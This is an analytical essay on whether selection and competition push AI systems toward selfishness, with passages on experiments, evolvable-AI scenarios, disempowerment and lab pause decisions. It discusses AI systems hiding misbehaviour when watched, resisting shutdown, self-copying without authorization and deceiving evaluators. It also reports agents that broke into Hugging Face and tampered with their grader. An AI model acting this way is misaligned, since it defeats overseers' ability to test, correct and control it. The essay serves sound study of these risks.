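Most of the debate responds to an argument by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Lewontin's conditions to AI and then adds claims about where selection leads. In outline, he argues that:

1. AI systems will vary, because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different tasks.
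2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers modify existing models, reuse their designs and training data, or have new systems imitate old ones.
3. Some systems will spread further than others. Being useful helps a system spread, but so does merely seeming useful, being hard to switch off, or gaining resources and influence.
4. Selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the mechanisms that produce altruism among animals, such as kinship, are unlikely to make AI systems altruistic toward people.
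5. Competition will push people to hand decisions over to AI systems, so human intentions will have less effect on which systems spread.
6. The most influential systems will therefore probably be selfish.

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. Lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would leave fewer copies and die out. Under this broad definition, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people develop systems that are more intelligent but harder to interpret, because people then have less control.

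One of Hendrycks's examples concerns the rules that companies give their AI agents. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of a law-abiding agent, plus some illegal ones, so it will generally do better. Suppose agents with this weaker rule earn 2 percent more per round, and owners copy agents in proportion to their earnings. If one agent in a hundred has the weaker rule at first, half will have it after about 230 rounds.

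If inspectors catch and withdraw 5 percent of the lawbreaking agents each round, the lawbreakers multiply by only 1.02 × 0.95, or about 0.97, relative to the others, and become rarer instead. In the lecture slides *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) calls his argument "a question of degree", because the intensity of evolution depends on the amount of competition and variation. The inspection example suggests that surroundings also affect the direction of evolution.

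The argument also assumes that selfish behaviour is bad for people. A mother who looks after her children spreads her own genes, but she may love them for their own sake. If people prefer to copy AI systems that care about human welfare, caring is selfish by Hendrycks's definition. He could reply that a system may spread just as well by seeming to care. Trainers can only reward what they believe to be true, so a system that knows more than they do may learn to tell them what they expect to hear.

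### Tame animals and wild ones

In *The Selfish Machine* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They think Hendrycks relies on two meanings of "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as selection in the wild, but the evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from the wild. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and have often killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding.

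In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection, arguing that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about biological theory but reply that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, whereas AI systems are still fully domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild, for example. But domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

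The comparison also shows a limit to the use of goal language. Breeders' taste for floppy ears already explains why cocker spaniels have them, so it adds nothing to say that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing irresistibly cute puppies. Boudry and Friederich conclude that talk of selfish replicators is useful mainly where no one is doing the selecting. This agrees with Dennett's standard that a description is worth having only if it saves effort.

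An animal cleverer than a spaniel might work out which traits its breeder wanted and fake them. Boudry and Friederich grant that an AI system could hide its selfishness in this way, but point out that it would have to be selfish already. For natural selection to explain the selfishness, each generation would have to be a little more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

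A system's ability to hide a trait doesn't explain why it has the trait, but a breeder can't select against a trait she never sees. Suppose one AI system in a hundred seizes resources whenever it can, and another one in a hundred does so only when no one is watching. A test that removes every system caught misbehaving will eliminate the first kind and leave the second slightly more common. Repeating the test won't make the second kind more selfish, but it won't eliminate it either.

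A drive to survive could also arise without selection. Omohundro and others have argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside as a separate question. If the argument is correct, an AI system could resist shutdown even if none of its ancestors had ever survived by doing so.

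### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, draw a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a *breeder scenario*, humans set the criteria and control which systems reproduce. In an *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises in an open environment that no one controls. For example, if programs copied themselves from server to server with small changes, those that found computing power and escaped deletion would multiply.

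Such systems could evolve much faster than animals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they could inherit what earlier systems had learned, and could improve by design rather than through chance mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes from unrelated bacteria. Boudry and Friederich counted such borrowing between lineages as a reason to consider AI evolution less Darwinian. Borrowing makes lines of descent hard to trace, but in bacteria it speeds up adaptation.

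Boudry sees the new distinction as the one he and Friederich had already made. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction". His commentary in the *Proceedings* that July was titled "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) report that he agrees with them about how dangerous uncontrolled evolution would be, but considers their "assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" overstated.

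They answer that even breeding can go wrong. Breeders of complex AI systems have to judge them by their behaviour, and a rare failure may never occur during testing. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, on average. It has about a 90 percent chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row, but it will then fail about ten times in its first million tasks. Boudry and Friederich describe a similar problem with plants. Breeders who knew nothing about DNA sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes because of a dormant gene.

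Müller and colleagues also cite claims that existing AI systems have copied themselves, in some cases without authorization. They see such copying as a possible step toward an ecosystem scenario, not as a result of evolution. Domesticated animals have taken a similar step by going wild, and *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of such cases, notes that domestication is not always one-way. Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI system could also go feral, and that many generations of competition for computing power and money would then probably produce the drives Hendrycks fears.

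The two sides therefore disagree mainly about timing and about what to do in the meantime. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But they then say the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome any expert considers possible. This is a stronger principle, because the Rio principle covers only cost-effective measures. They most strongly recommend central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. They say this control would have to be "absolute and complete", which could make it expensive.

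Regulators would also need to know which systems to cover. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want developers to assess five things: whether a system can start new copies of itself; whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later copies; whether anything rewrites or recombines them; whether rewards, benchmarks or sales favour some variants over others; and what the system can reach, such as cloud computing or robots. They think regulators should ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is.

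Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of those they propose are prohibitions or procedures. They say, for instance, that systems should not acquire cloud computing on their own and that developers should be able to revoke any variant. Rana and Singh give no figure for how much variation or inheritance is too much. Such a figure could come from the records they want developers to keep of which prompts, memories and models descend from which. An auditor could apply the Price equation to these records to calculate whether systems that resist shutdown leave more copies than systems that don't.

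### A market in arithmetic

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao state their view in the title of a 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) shows that selection can spread an undesirable trait without any selfish motive. The experiment used populations of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic questions for money. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before its task.

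In each round, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, there was no charge for errors, but agents paid 1 unit for every *token* (a word or part of a word) they produced. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the experimenters' program chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

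Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had information about how the market paid. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't plan or learn. In a neutral condition without money, the program replaced two random agents each round with rewritten copies of other random agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

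| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Tokens per correct answer, last round | about 470 | 1,600 | about 570 |
| Original 20 lineages still present at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

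The first agents lost money quickly under the payment rules. In the market that fined errors, an agent that was right 37 percent of the time lost an average of 500 × 0.63 − 100, or 215 units a round. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round. Either would go bankrupt in about five rounds. By the last round, agents in the market that fined errors were making a profit. In the market that charged for tokens, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round, slowly enough to outlast most of its predecessors. In eight of the ten runs of that market, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

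The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, though they may mean that Claude tends to rewrite prompts in ways that encourage more working out. Such a tendency would still be blind by the test Kronfeldner took from Sober, because Claude did not favour these prompts for the profits they would bring. Selection explains the higher accuracy in one market and the drop in both accuracy and token use in the other, when the results are compared with the neutral condition. The experiment doesn't establish that selection caused the rise in token use in the market that fined errors.

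"The market wanted cheap answers" is a fair summary of part of this. Someone who saw the market that charged for tokens this way would have expected short answers, and could have guessed that the prompts would come to include lines like "Silence is mandatory". Where errors brought fines, the prompts included "Double-check your calculations" instead.

But the summary is misleading about accuracy. In the market that supposedly wanted cheap correct answers, agents used about 840 tokens per correct answer at the start and 1,600 at the end. In the market that fined errors and charged nothing for tokens, they ended up using less than a third of that final number. A buyer who wanted cheap correct answers would have changed the payment rule, but the market had no way to detect the problem.

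The market paid the same for wrong answers as for right ones, so it did not reward inaccuracy either. Accuracy fell because this model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was almost as high in the neutral condition. Biologists call these *correlated traits*. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* using few tokens and selection *of* inaccuracy, just as in his toy there was selection for small balls and selection of green ones.

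The Price equation gives the same result without attributing a goal to the market. Suppose half the agents use 400 tokens and are right 80 percent of the time, and the other half use 100 tokens and are right 20 percent of the time. If charging for tokens gives the brief agents three times as many copies, they will make up three-quarters of the next generation, and average accuracy will fall from 50 to 35 percent. Because accuracy isn't part of the payment rule, predicting the fall would require studying the model as well as the market.

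Different models might respond differently to the same selection. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which AI agents played a game about donating to one another, and the more successful half survived each generation. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those built on GPT-4o. The agents knew the rules, and the experiment had no neutral condition, so something other than selection may have caused the changes. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that knowing about selection alone is enough to predict selfishness or altruism.

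Pilgrim and colleagues set the rules of reproduction in their experiment, so this was a breeder scenario, and an unwanted trait spread even though nothing had gone feral. Boudry and Friederich's point that the breeder's criteria matter still holds, but those criteria can have effects the breeder never considered. However, the unwanted trait was inaccuracy, which is not a drive. The agents were selfish only in Hendrycks's broad sense, and none tried to avoid bankruptcy. To show that selection can produce a drive to survive, an experiment would need variants that differ in how they respond to a threat of removal.

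The evidence is also limited to one model and one kind of task. In a pilot study, Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the rewriting prompt, the number of agents and the number of rounds. They chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and token use were connected. In real markets, many customers would notice that nine answers in ten were wrong. The result is more worrying for work that customers can't or don't check.

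### Programs that design their successors

In the arithmetic market, each new prompt was a variation on an old one. Harris instead considers AI systems that design their successors from scratch, so a program may have little in common with its parent. He pictures the possible programs as a tree that keeps branching and never returns to an earlier point. Each program determines which successors it is likely to propose, and humans set its fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants get.

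Fitness need not rise in this model, even if humans always give more resources to better programs. If every program proposes only one successor, and each successor is worse than its parent, there is nothing better to choose and fitness may fall to zero. A program can also be excellent at its job but poor at designing successors. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A has three descendants and B has one. After three generations, A's line has three members and B's has four.

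Harris therefore measures a program's long-run success by its *lineage exponent*. If f̄₁, f̄₂ and so on are the mean fitnesses of its line in successive generations, the exponent is the value that

(f̄₁ × f̄₂ × … × f̄ₜ)^(1/t)

approaches as *t* grows. It is 1 for program A and 2 for program B. Selection in this model favours lines with a high exponent, whether or not the program that founded the line was any good itself.

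Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest value the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed positive chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants stay identical to it. Harris calls the second condition *η-locking*. It matters because, without locking, a good design can disappear when its owner replaces it with something worse. Suppose only one successor in a thousand is locked, but the locked line doubles each generation while the others grow by half. The locked line will be as numerous as all the others combined after about 24 generations.

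The condition may not hold even though software makes exact copying easy, because a program whose task is to design something better might never propose a copy of itself. Without locking, or another condition with the same effect, Harris's model gives no general reason to expect fitness to rise. Fisher's theorem doesn't give one either, because it assumes that offspring have the same fitness as their parents.

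High fitness may also be bad for people. If a program's usefulness is only correlated with its fitness, and there is no limit to the harm a program can do, the outcome can be catastrophic even when fitness reaches its maximum. For example, if 999 of 1,000 programs each do 1 unit of good and the other does 10,000 units of harm, the average is about 9 units of net harm per program.

Deception can also make a program fitter without making it more useful. Suppose people judge programs by talking to them, and allocate computing power according to each program's real capability plus whatever it gains by deceiving them. An honest program with a capability of 8 gets 8 units. A program with a capability of 7 gets 9 if deception gains it 2, and a program with a capability of 8 that deceives equally well gets 10. Harris proves that selection in such a case favours capability and deception together.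 This can happen without any program intending to deceive, as long as the false impressions it creates bring it resources.

Harris tentatively suggests basing reproduction on performance in a well-defined computational task instead of on human judgement. If lying doesn't help a program reproduce, the honest program with a capability of 8 beats the deceptive one with 7. But an objective criterion can still be the wrong one. The number of tokens an agent produces is objective, and selecting for it ruined the agents' arithmetic.

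Agents may also interfere with the test itself. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, each with a cybersecurity task, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. As Brennan and colleagues point out, the incident doesn't show how the agents came to behave this way, so it isn't evidence that selection among AI systems had favoured such behaviour.

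### Systems that choose their own variants

Even when humans decide which agents to copy, selection among the copies can favour behaviour that no single agent would choose for itself. Brennan and colleagues imagine a line of identical agents that can either complete a task or obey a rule of conduct. In 80 percent of generations, all the agents that complete the task leave copies, and in the other 20 percent, all those that obey the rule do. The rest leave none.

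Suppose the environment rewards completing a task in 80 percent of generations and obeying a rule in the other 20 percent. A single agent does best by always completing the task, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. But if all the agents do this, their line dies out the first time the environment rewards obedience, and it has only about a 1 percent chance of lasting 20 generations. The line grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of the agents complete the task and 20 percent obey the rule, although agents then succeed only 68 percent of the time on average. Selection would favour this mix without any agent intending it, and the favoured mix would change with the pattern of rewards.

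Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use the same model to compare three ways in which a population could reach the best mix after its environment changes:

- In *Darwinian* evolution, each agent inherits a fixed behaviour, and selection makes the better behaviours more common. This can take extremely long if the best behaviour is rare at first.
- In *Lamarckian* evolution, agents also learn from experience and pass on what they have learned.
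- In *agent-directed* evolution, agents also generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best, and they decide how many variants to try.

If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest. Trying more variants always speeds up adaptation, but each additional variant helps less. Even on the easiest problems, going from 100 variants to 1,000 adds only about as much speed as going from 10 to 100, and on harder problems the total gain is limited. An agent that uses resources to try each variant should therefore try more of them when each takes fewer resources or when the agent learns less effectively.

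By the definitions used so far, such a process isn't blind, because the agent evaluates what each variant would achieve and adjusts its search when the drawbacks or benefits change. The process also meets the definition of an agent, which chooses actions for their expected effects. "It wants its successors to score well" could then be literally true, just as a breeder can literally want long-eared rabbits. Simple versions already exist. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Lo and Zhao mention, AI agents modify their own code, test the results and keep the changes that work. Boudry and Friederich likewise think an AI system that planned its own improvements would be no more subject to blind selection than a domesticated animal is.

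Harris thinks it is unhelpful to attribute intentions to AI systems in this context, because the successors a program proposes follow mechanically from its code and the computer it runs on. A chess program's moves also follow mechanically from its code and hardware, but Dennett's example showed that knowing its goal can still save a great deal of calculation. In Harris's own model, though, intentions would predict very little, because he assumes that programs can't change how they design successors in response to what people or other programs do. The ability to respond in this way would make it worth asking what a program wants.

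If a system does have such a goal, the goal is to satisfy its evaluator, and the evaluator may be wrong. Suppose the environment still rewards task completion 80 percent of the time, but an agent judges its variants by a test based on a figure of 95 percent. The more variants it tries, the sooner 95 percent of its line will be completing the task. The line will then grow about 13 percent more slowly per generation, on average, than it would with the right mix, and after ten generations it will typically be about a quarter of the size it could have been. Its test scores will have risen in the meantime. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct the population's behaviour, because it acts on actual outcomes rather than test scores, but this may be slow.

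This kind of selection would still be blind even if every agent in the population planned its own successors. Agents whose plans happened to suit the environment would leave more copies, just as Alchian's firms survived by calculation or by luck. The goals would belong to the agents and need not include survival. For example, a system could direct its own evolution without any drive to stay alive by designing a better successor and then deleting itself to free the hardware.

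## What treating competition as an agent predicts about AI developers

The people who run AI companies plan years ahead, yet some of them describe the race between their companies as one they can't stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. Calling this competition "Moloch" implies some things that are true of it and others that would be true only if it were an agent.

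### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) uses the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for much of what people mean by Moloch. Such a process tends to happen regardless of which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because almost anyone can walk at the front and choose the way. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, explains in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles such as producer and consumer account for the outcomes of such processes better than the particular firms that fill them.

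Critch's main illustration is a story about companies that adopt software able to manage staff better than managers do. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and eventually they use up farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't. In this version, the companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow. In a second version, the software replaces engineers before managers, and in a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies. All three versions end the same way because companies that produce faster gain on the rest. Critch wrote all three, so the shared ending illustrates his idea but isn't evidence that such an outcome is likely.

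The stories do have the features that make "Moloch" an apt name. Nobody chooses the outcome. Replacing a manager, or even a whole company, changes little, because someone else takes over the role. The pressure also comes back after one company resists it, because the customers that company turns away go to its rivals.

Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps production getting faster. He puts quotation marks around "care" when he writes that the pressure doesn't care which version of the story happens, and he declines to treat such processes as agents because he thinks doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want to do so anyway, he sketches a definition in which an agent could be a robust process that runs on several other agents and tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. The group on its way to the restaurant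 also meets this definition, so meeting it is weak evidence that a process has aims of its own.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, replied that competition explains why the companies in these stories produce and reinvest as much as they can, but not why their owners stop benefiting. If each company's software did what the shareholders wanted, it would use some of the output to keep them alive and warn them when food or oxygen was running short. Christiano concluded that the disaster requires AI systems that fail their own owners, which is the familiar problem of aligning one system with one user.

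Critch answered that the failure could come in small steps. A board might at first meet often with its automated chief executive to correct the system's course. Rivals drop such meetings to move faster, so this board drops them too, while wishing that everyone would stop. He also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano thinks that a system that keeps its owners content while drifting from what they want is already a central example of misalignment.

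They agree that competitive pressure exists but disagree about how much of the harm it explains. Christiano's question is a good check on any sentence that begins "Moloch wants", because competition can determine how much companies produce without determining what they do with their output.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system disobeyed. People influence economies and governments partly through purchases and votes, and partly because these institutions need human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. In the United States, for example, workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of national output for over a century. If machines did most of the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

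The best evidence for this last step comes from states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the government supports everyone who has lost their wages, those people rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that each step can follow from the local incentives of companies, officials and consumers, without any person or machine planning it.

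### What "Moloch wants" adds

A process can be robust without having a purpose. But the claim that Moloch wants companies to cut corners on safety, if taken seriously, implies that competition has one purpose, looks ahead, fights back against countermeasures, tries to preserve itself and will win in the end.

Incentives can push a company in several directions at once, depending on what customers, investors, courts and governments reward. If competition had a single purpose, such as building powerful AI as fast as possible, it would push a company the same way in every part of its business. Critch mentions research showing that industries have also had races to the top and to the middle. El and Zou, who studied language models that learn to win over audiences, found a small example of mixed incentives when they tried to train one of OpenAI's models through its commercial service. OpenAI's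 system rejected the job because it concerned elections, but OpenAI had no comparable ban on training models for sales or social media engagement. The company had the same rivals in all three cases, so a general drive for speed doesn't explain why it was strict only about elections, whereas the risk of a political scandal might.

Foresight is harder to test because the people in a race have it themselves. Kulveit and colleagues describe companies and workers who stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it. Fewer people then have the skill, which makes the replacement more necessary. The companies and workers make these forecasts themselves, so this can happen without the future preparing its own arrival, as Land imagined. A wrong forecast would have the same effect. If hospitals stopped training radiologists ten years too early, there would be a shortage of them. An agent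 planning the transition would try to avoid such mistakes, while people looking after their own investments will make them whenever they misjudge the technology.

A company that holds back may feel that something is fighting it, even when nobody is opposing it. Suppose four developers each have a quarter of the customers, and one withdraws a risky product. If its customers spread evenly among the other three, each of those will have a third of the market. If a law makes all four withdraw the product, the customers have no rival to go to, but the developers may still lobby against the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect this, and they add that the incentive to get around a restriction grows with the value it sacrifices.

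On the plain account, opposition comes from whoever stands to lose money. A Moloch that defended itself would oppose anything that slowed AI development, even if the burden fell equally on everyone and no company lost ground. The chief executives' remarks about regulation fit the plain account better, because they suggest that companies might accept limits from a regulator that they wouldn't impose on themselves. But executives can make such remarks without committing to anything. Better evidence would be how the companies lobby when a law that binds all of them comes to a vote.

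Competition also does little to preserve itself. Two rivals can often earn more by merging or fixing prices, and their owners may be delighted to see the race end. Governments have competition laws partly to prevent this. The walkers in Critch's example would bring back a stray, but if they heard that the restaurant had closed, they would all stop without objection. Critch observes that it can even be easier to persuade a whole group to change its plans than to persuade one member to leave. People will try to keep their jobs and shares in AI companies, which may prolong a race, but the same interest would lead them to welcome a monopoly if they owned part of it.

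### Whether competition has to win

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the reasoning behind the last prediction in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. The argument is that the winner of a competition gains power, and power has no particular connection with goodness. Giving up something good for more power therefore always improves the odds of winning, and eventually nothing good is left. Carlsmith notes that this depends on several empirical questions, including how much of a competitive disadvantage the various kinds of goodness are and how well agents smarter than people would coordinate.

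The size of the disadvantage matters a great deal. Christiano gave the example of a person who saves 95 percent of their income in a future economy where the average is 99 percent, and estimated that their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is smaller. The person's wealth grows by a factor of

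10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900,

so they still have about 69 percent of their original share. On these assumptions, competition does work against people who spend more on living well, but so slowly that they have a long time in which to respond.

Critch thought that small advantages would matter more in the early years of advanced AI. Part of one country might put efficiency ahead of other values and help that country gain on a rival, too gradually to alarm anyone. By the time the rival noticed, it might feel forced to do the same. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that a handful of governments have authority over most of the AI industry and could force a slowdown if advisers, human or artificial, told them truthfully that the alternative was extinction. He granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks anyway, though he thought it unlikely. They disagree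 about speed, warning and how many governments have to agree, none of which follows from the existence of competition alone.

Kulveit and colleagues sometimes sound more certain. They write that people who resist the pressure to hand work over to AI will eventually lose their place to those who don't, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing human disempowerment. But they also think intervention is still possible. They propose measures such as human oversight of critical decisions and progressive taxes on revenue from AI, though they warn that these will work much less well if only some countries adopt them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this kind of scenario, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, openly or not, uninterrupted progress in AI.

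### A dropped pledge and several pauses

In 2026, AI companies gave up a commitment to restraint but also held back some of their work. On February 24, Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. According to Semafor, the old policy committed Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The new version dropped this pledge.

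*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic did not weaken any of the safeguards it already had. But the company turned some demanding safeguards, including a high standard of security, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular risk reports and published a list of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic cited its competitors as the reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now has an appendix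 on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic changed its policy because of a forecast about what would happen if it paused alone. It didn't have to lose to a rival first, so this wasn't selection, though critics could call it Moloch at work. A few large developers that rarely close or produce copies of themselves are hardly a population under selection anyway. If the weakest of five went bankrupt, that would be only about a third of a bit of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure. Investors can also move money between developers, but they too act on forecasts.

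A small game illustrates how a forecast can have this effect. Suppose a company values the possible outcomes as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company continues | 3 | 2 |

The company's favorite outcome is a joint pause, and its least favorite is pausing alone. If *p* is the probability that the rival will pause, then pausing is worth 4p on average and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A company that lowers its estimate from 70 to 60 percent will therefore give up its plan to pause, even though its values haven't changed and no company has gone out of business.

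The decision is still open to criticism, because a forecast can be mistaken or merely convenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the change as Anthropic replacing hard commitments with its own judgement that the benefits of a release exceed the risks. He thinks it is better to break a commitment openly now than silently later. Expectations about rivals can also favour safety. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised to match competitors' safeguards that are more effective than its own if it can adopt them at a similar cost.

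In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic had found that its own models had breached outside organizations during tests, and it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

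A Moloch that wanted speed above all else would not have allowed these delays, and one with foresight would have steered the companies away from the incidents that led to them. The pauses also pose a problem for anyone who took Anthropic's argument in February to mean that no company could risk pausing unless the others did.

The game can account for both if continuing had become more costly. Suppose that an incident takes an amount *c* off the value of continuing, whatever the rival does. The reasons might include angry customers, lawsuits, the attention of regulators or the managers' own fear of doing harm. Pausing is now better if

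4p > 2 + p − c, or p > (2 − c)/3.

If *c* is 1, the company should pause when the chance that its rival will pause is even slightly better than one in three. If *c* is more than 2, the company should pause even if it is sure that the rival won't. Anthropic could drop a pause promise in February and pause some of its training a few months later without being inconsistent.

I have to choose the numbers in such a game after the event, so a good fit proves little.

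The account is more useful for predicting later pauses. They should mostly follow incidents at the company itself, cover the activity that caused the trouble, and end once new safeguards have made it less risky to continue. The pauses of 2026 fit this prediction so far. They were short and partial, and in early September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one it shelved. But these are only a few cases at two companies, and we can't tell from them whether the managers were more afraid of harm to their company or to others. Expectations and rules may also change again. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July.

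### What El and Zou's training rewarded

El and Zou's "Moloch's Bargain" looks like direct evidence that competition makes AI systems dishonest. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two drafts for each product, candidate or article. Twenty simulated readers, all played by another language model, commented on the drafts and each picked the one they preferred. They then trained the model on the draft that most readers picked. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

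They used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing, and had GPT-4o check the results for false claims and other problems. The table gives some of the results. A gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50 percent, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Trained on | Gain | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
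| Sales | Qwen | Choices | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Llama | Choices | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Choices and comments | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Llama | Choices and comments | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | Choices and comments | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Choices and comments | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Two of the paper's best-known figures, the 6.3 percent gain in "sales" and the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, come from different versions of the training, and the "sales" figure measures simulated readers' preferences. Another, the 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, is correct for Qwen and means that GPT-4o flagged about 49 of 1,024 posts instead of about 17. In one case, a trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

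False claims became more common in most cases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. But false claims and popularity didn't always rise together. After training on choices, Qwen's sales pitches contained over 50% more false claims but were barely more popular, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou repeated the experiment, describing the readers by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns again rose by almost a fifth on average, but disinformation in campaigns didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

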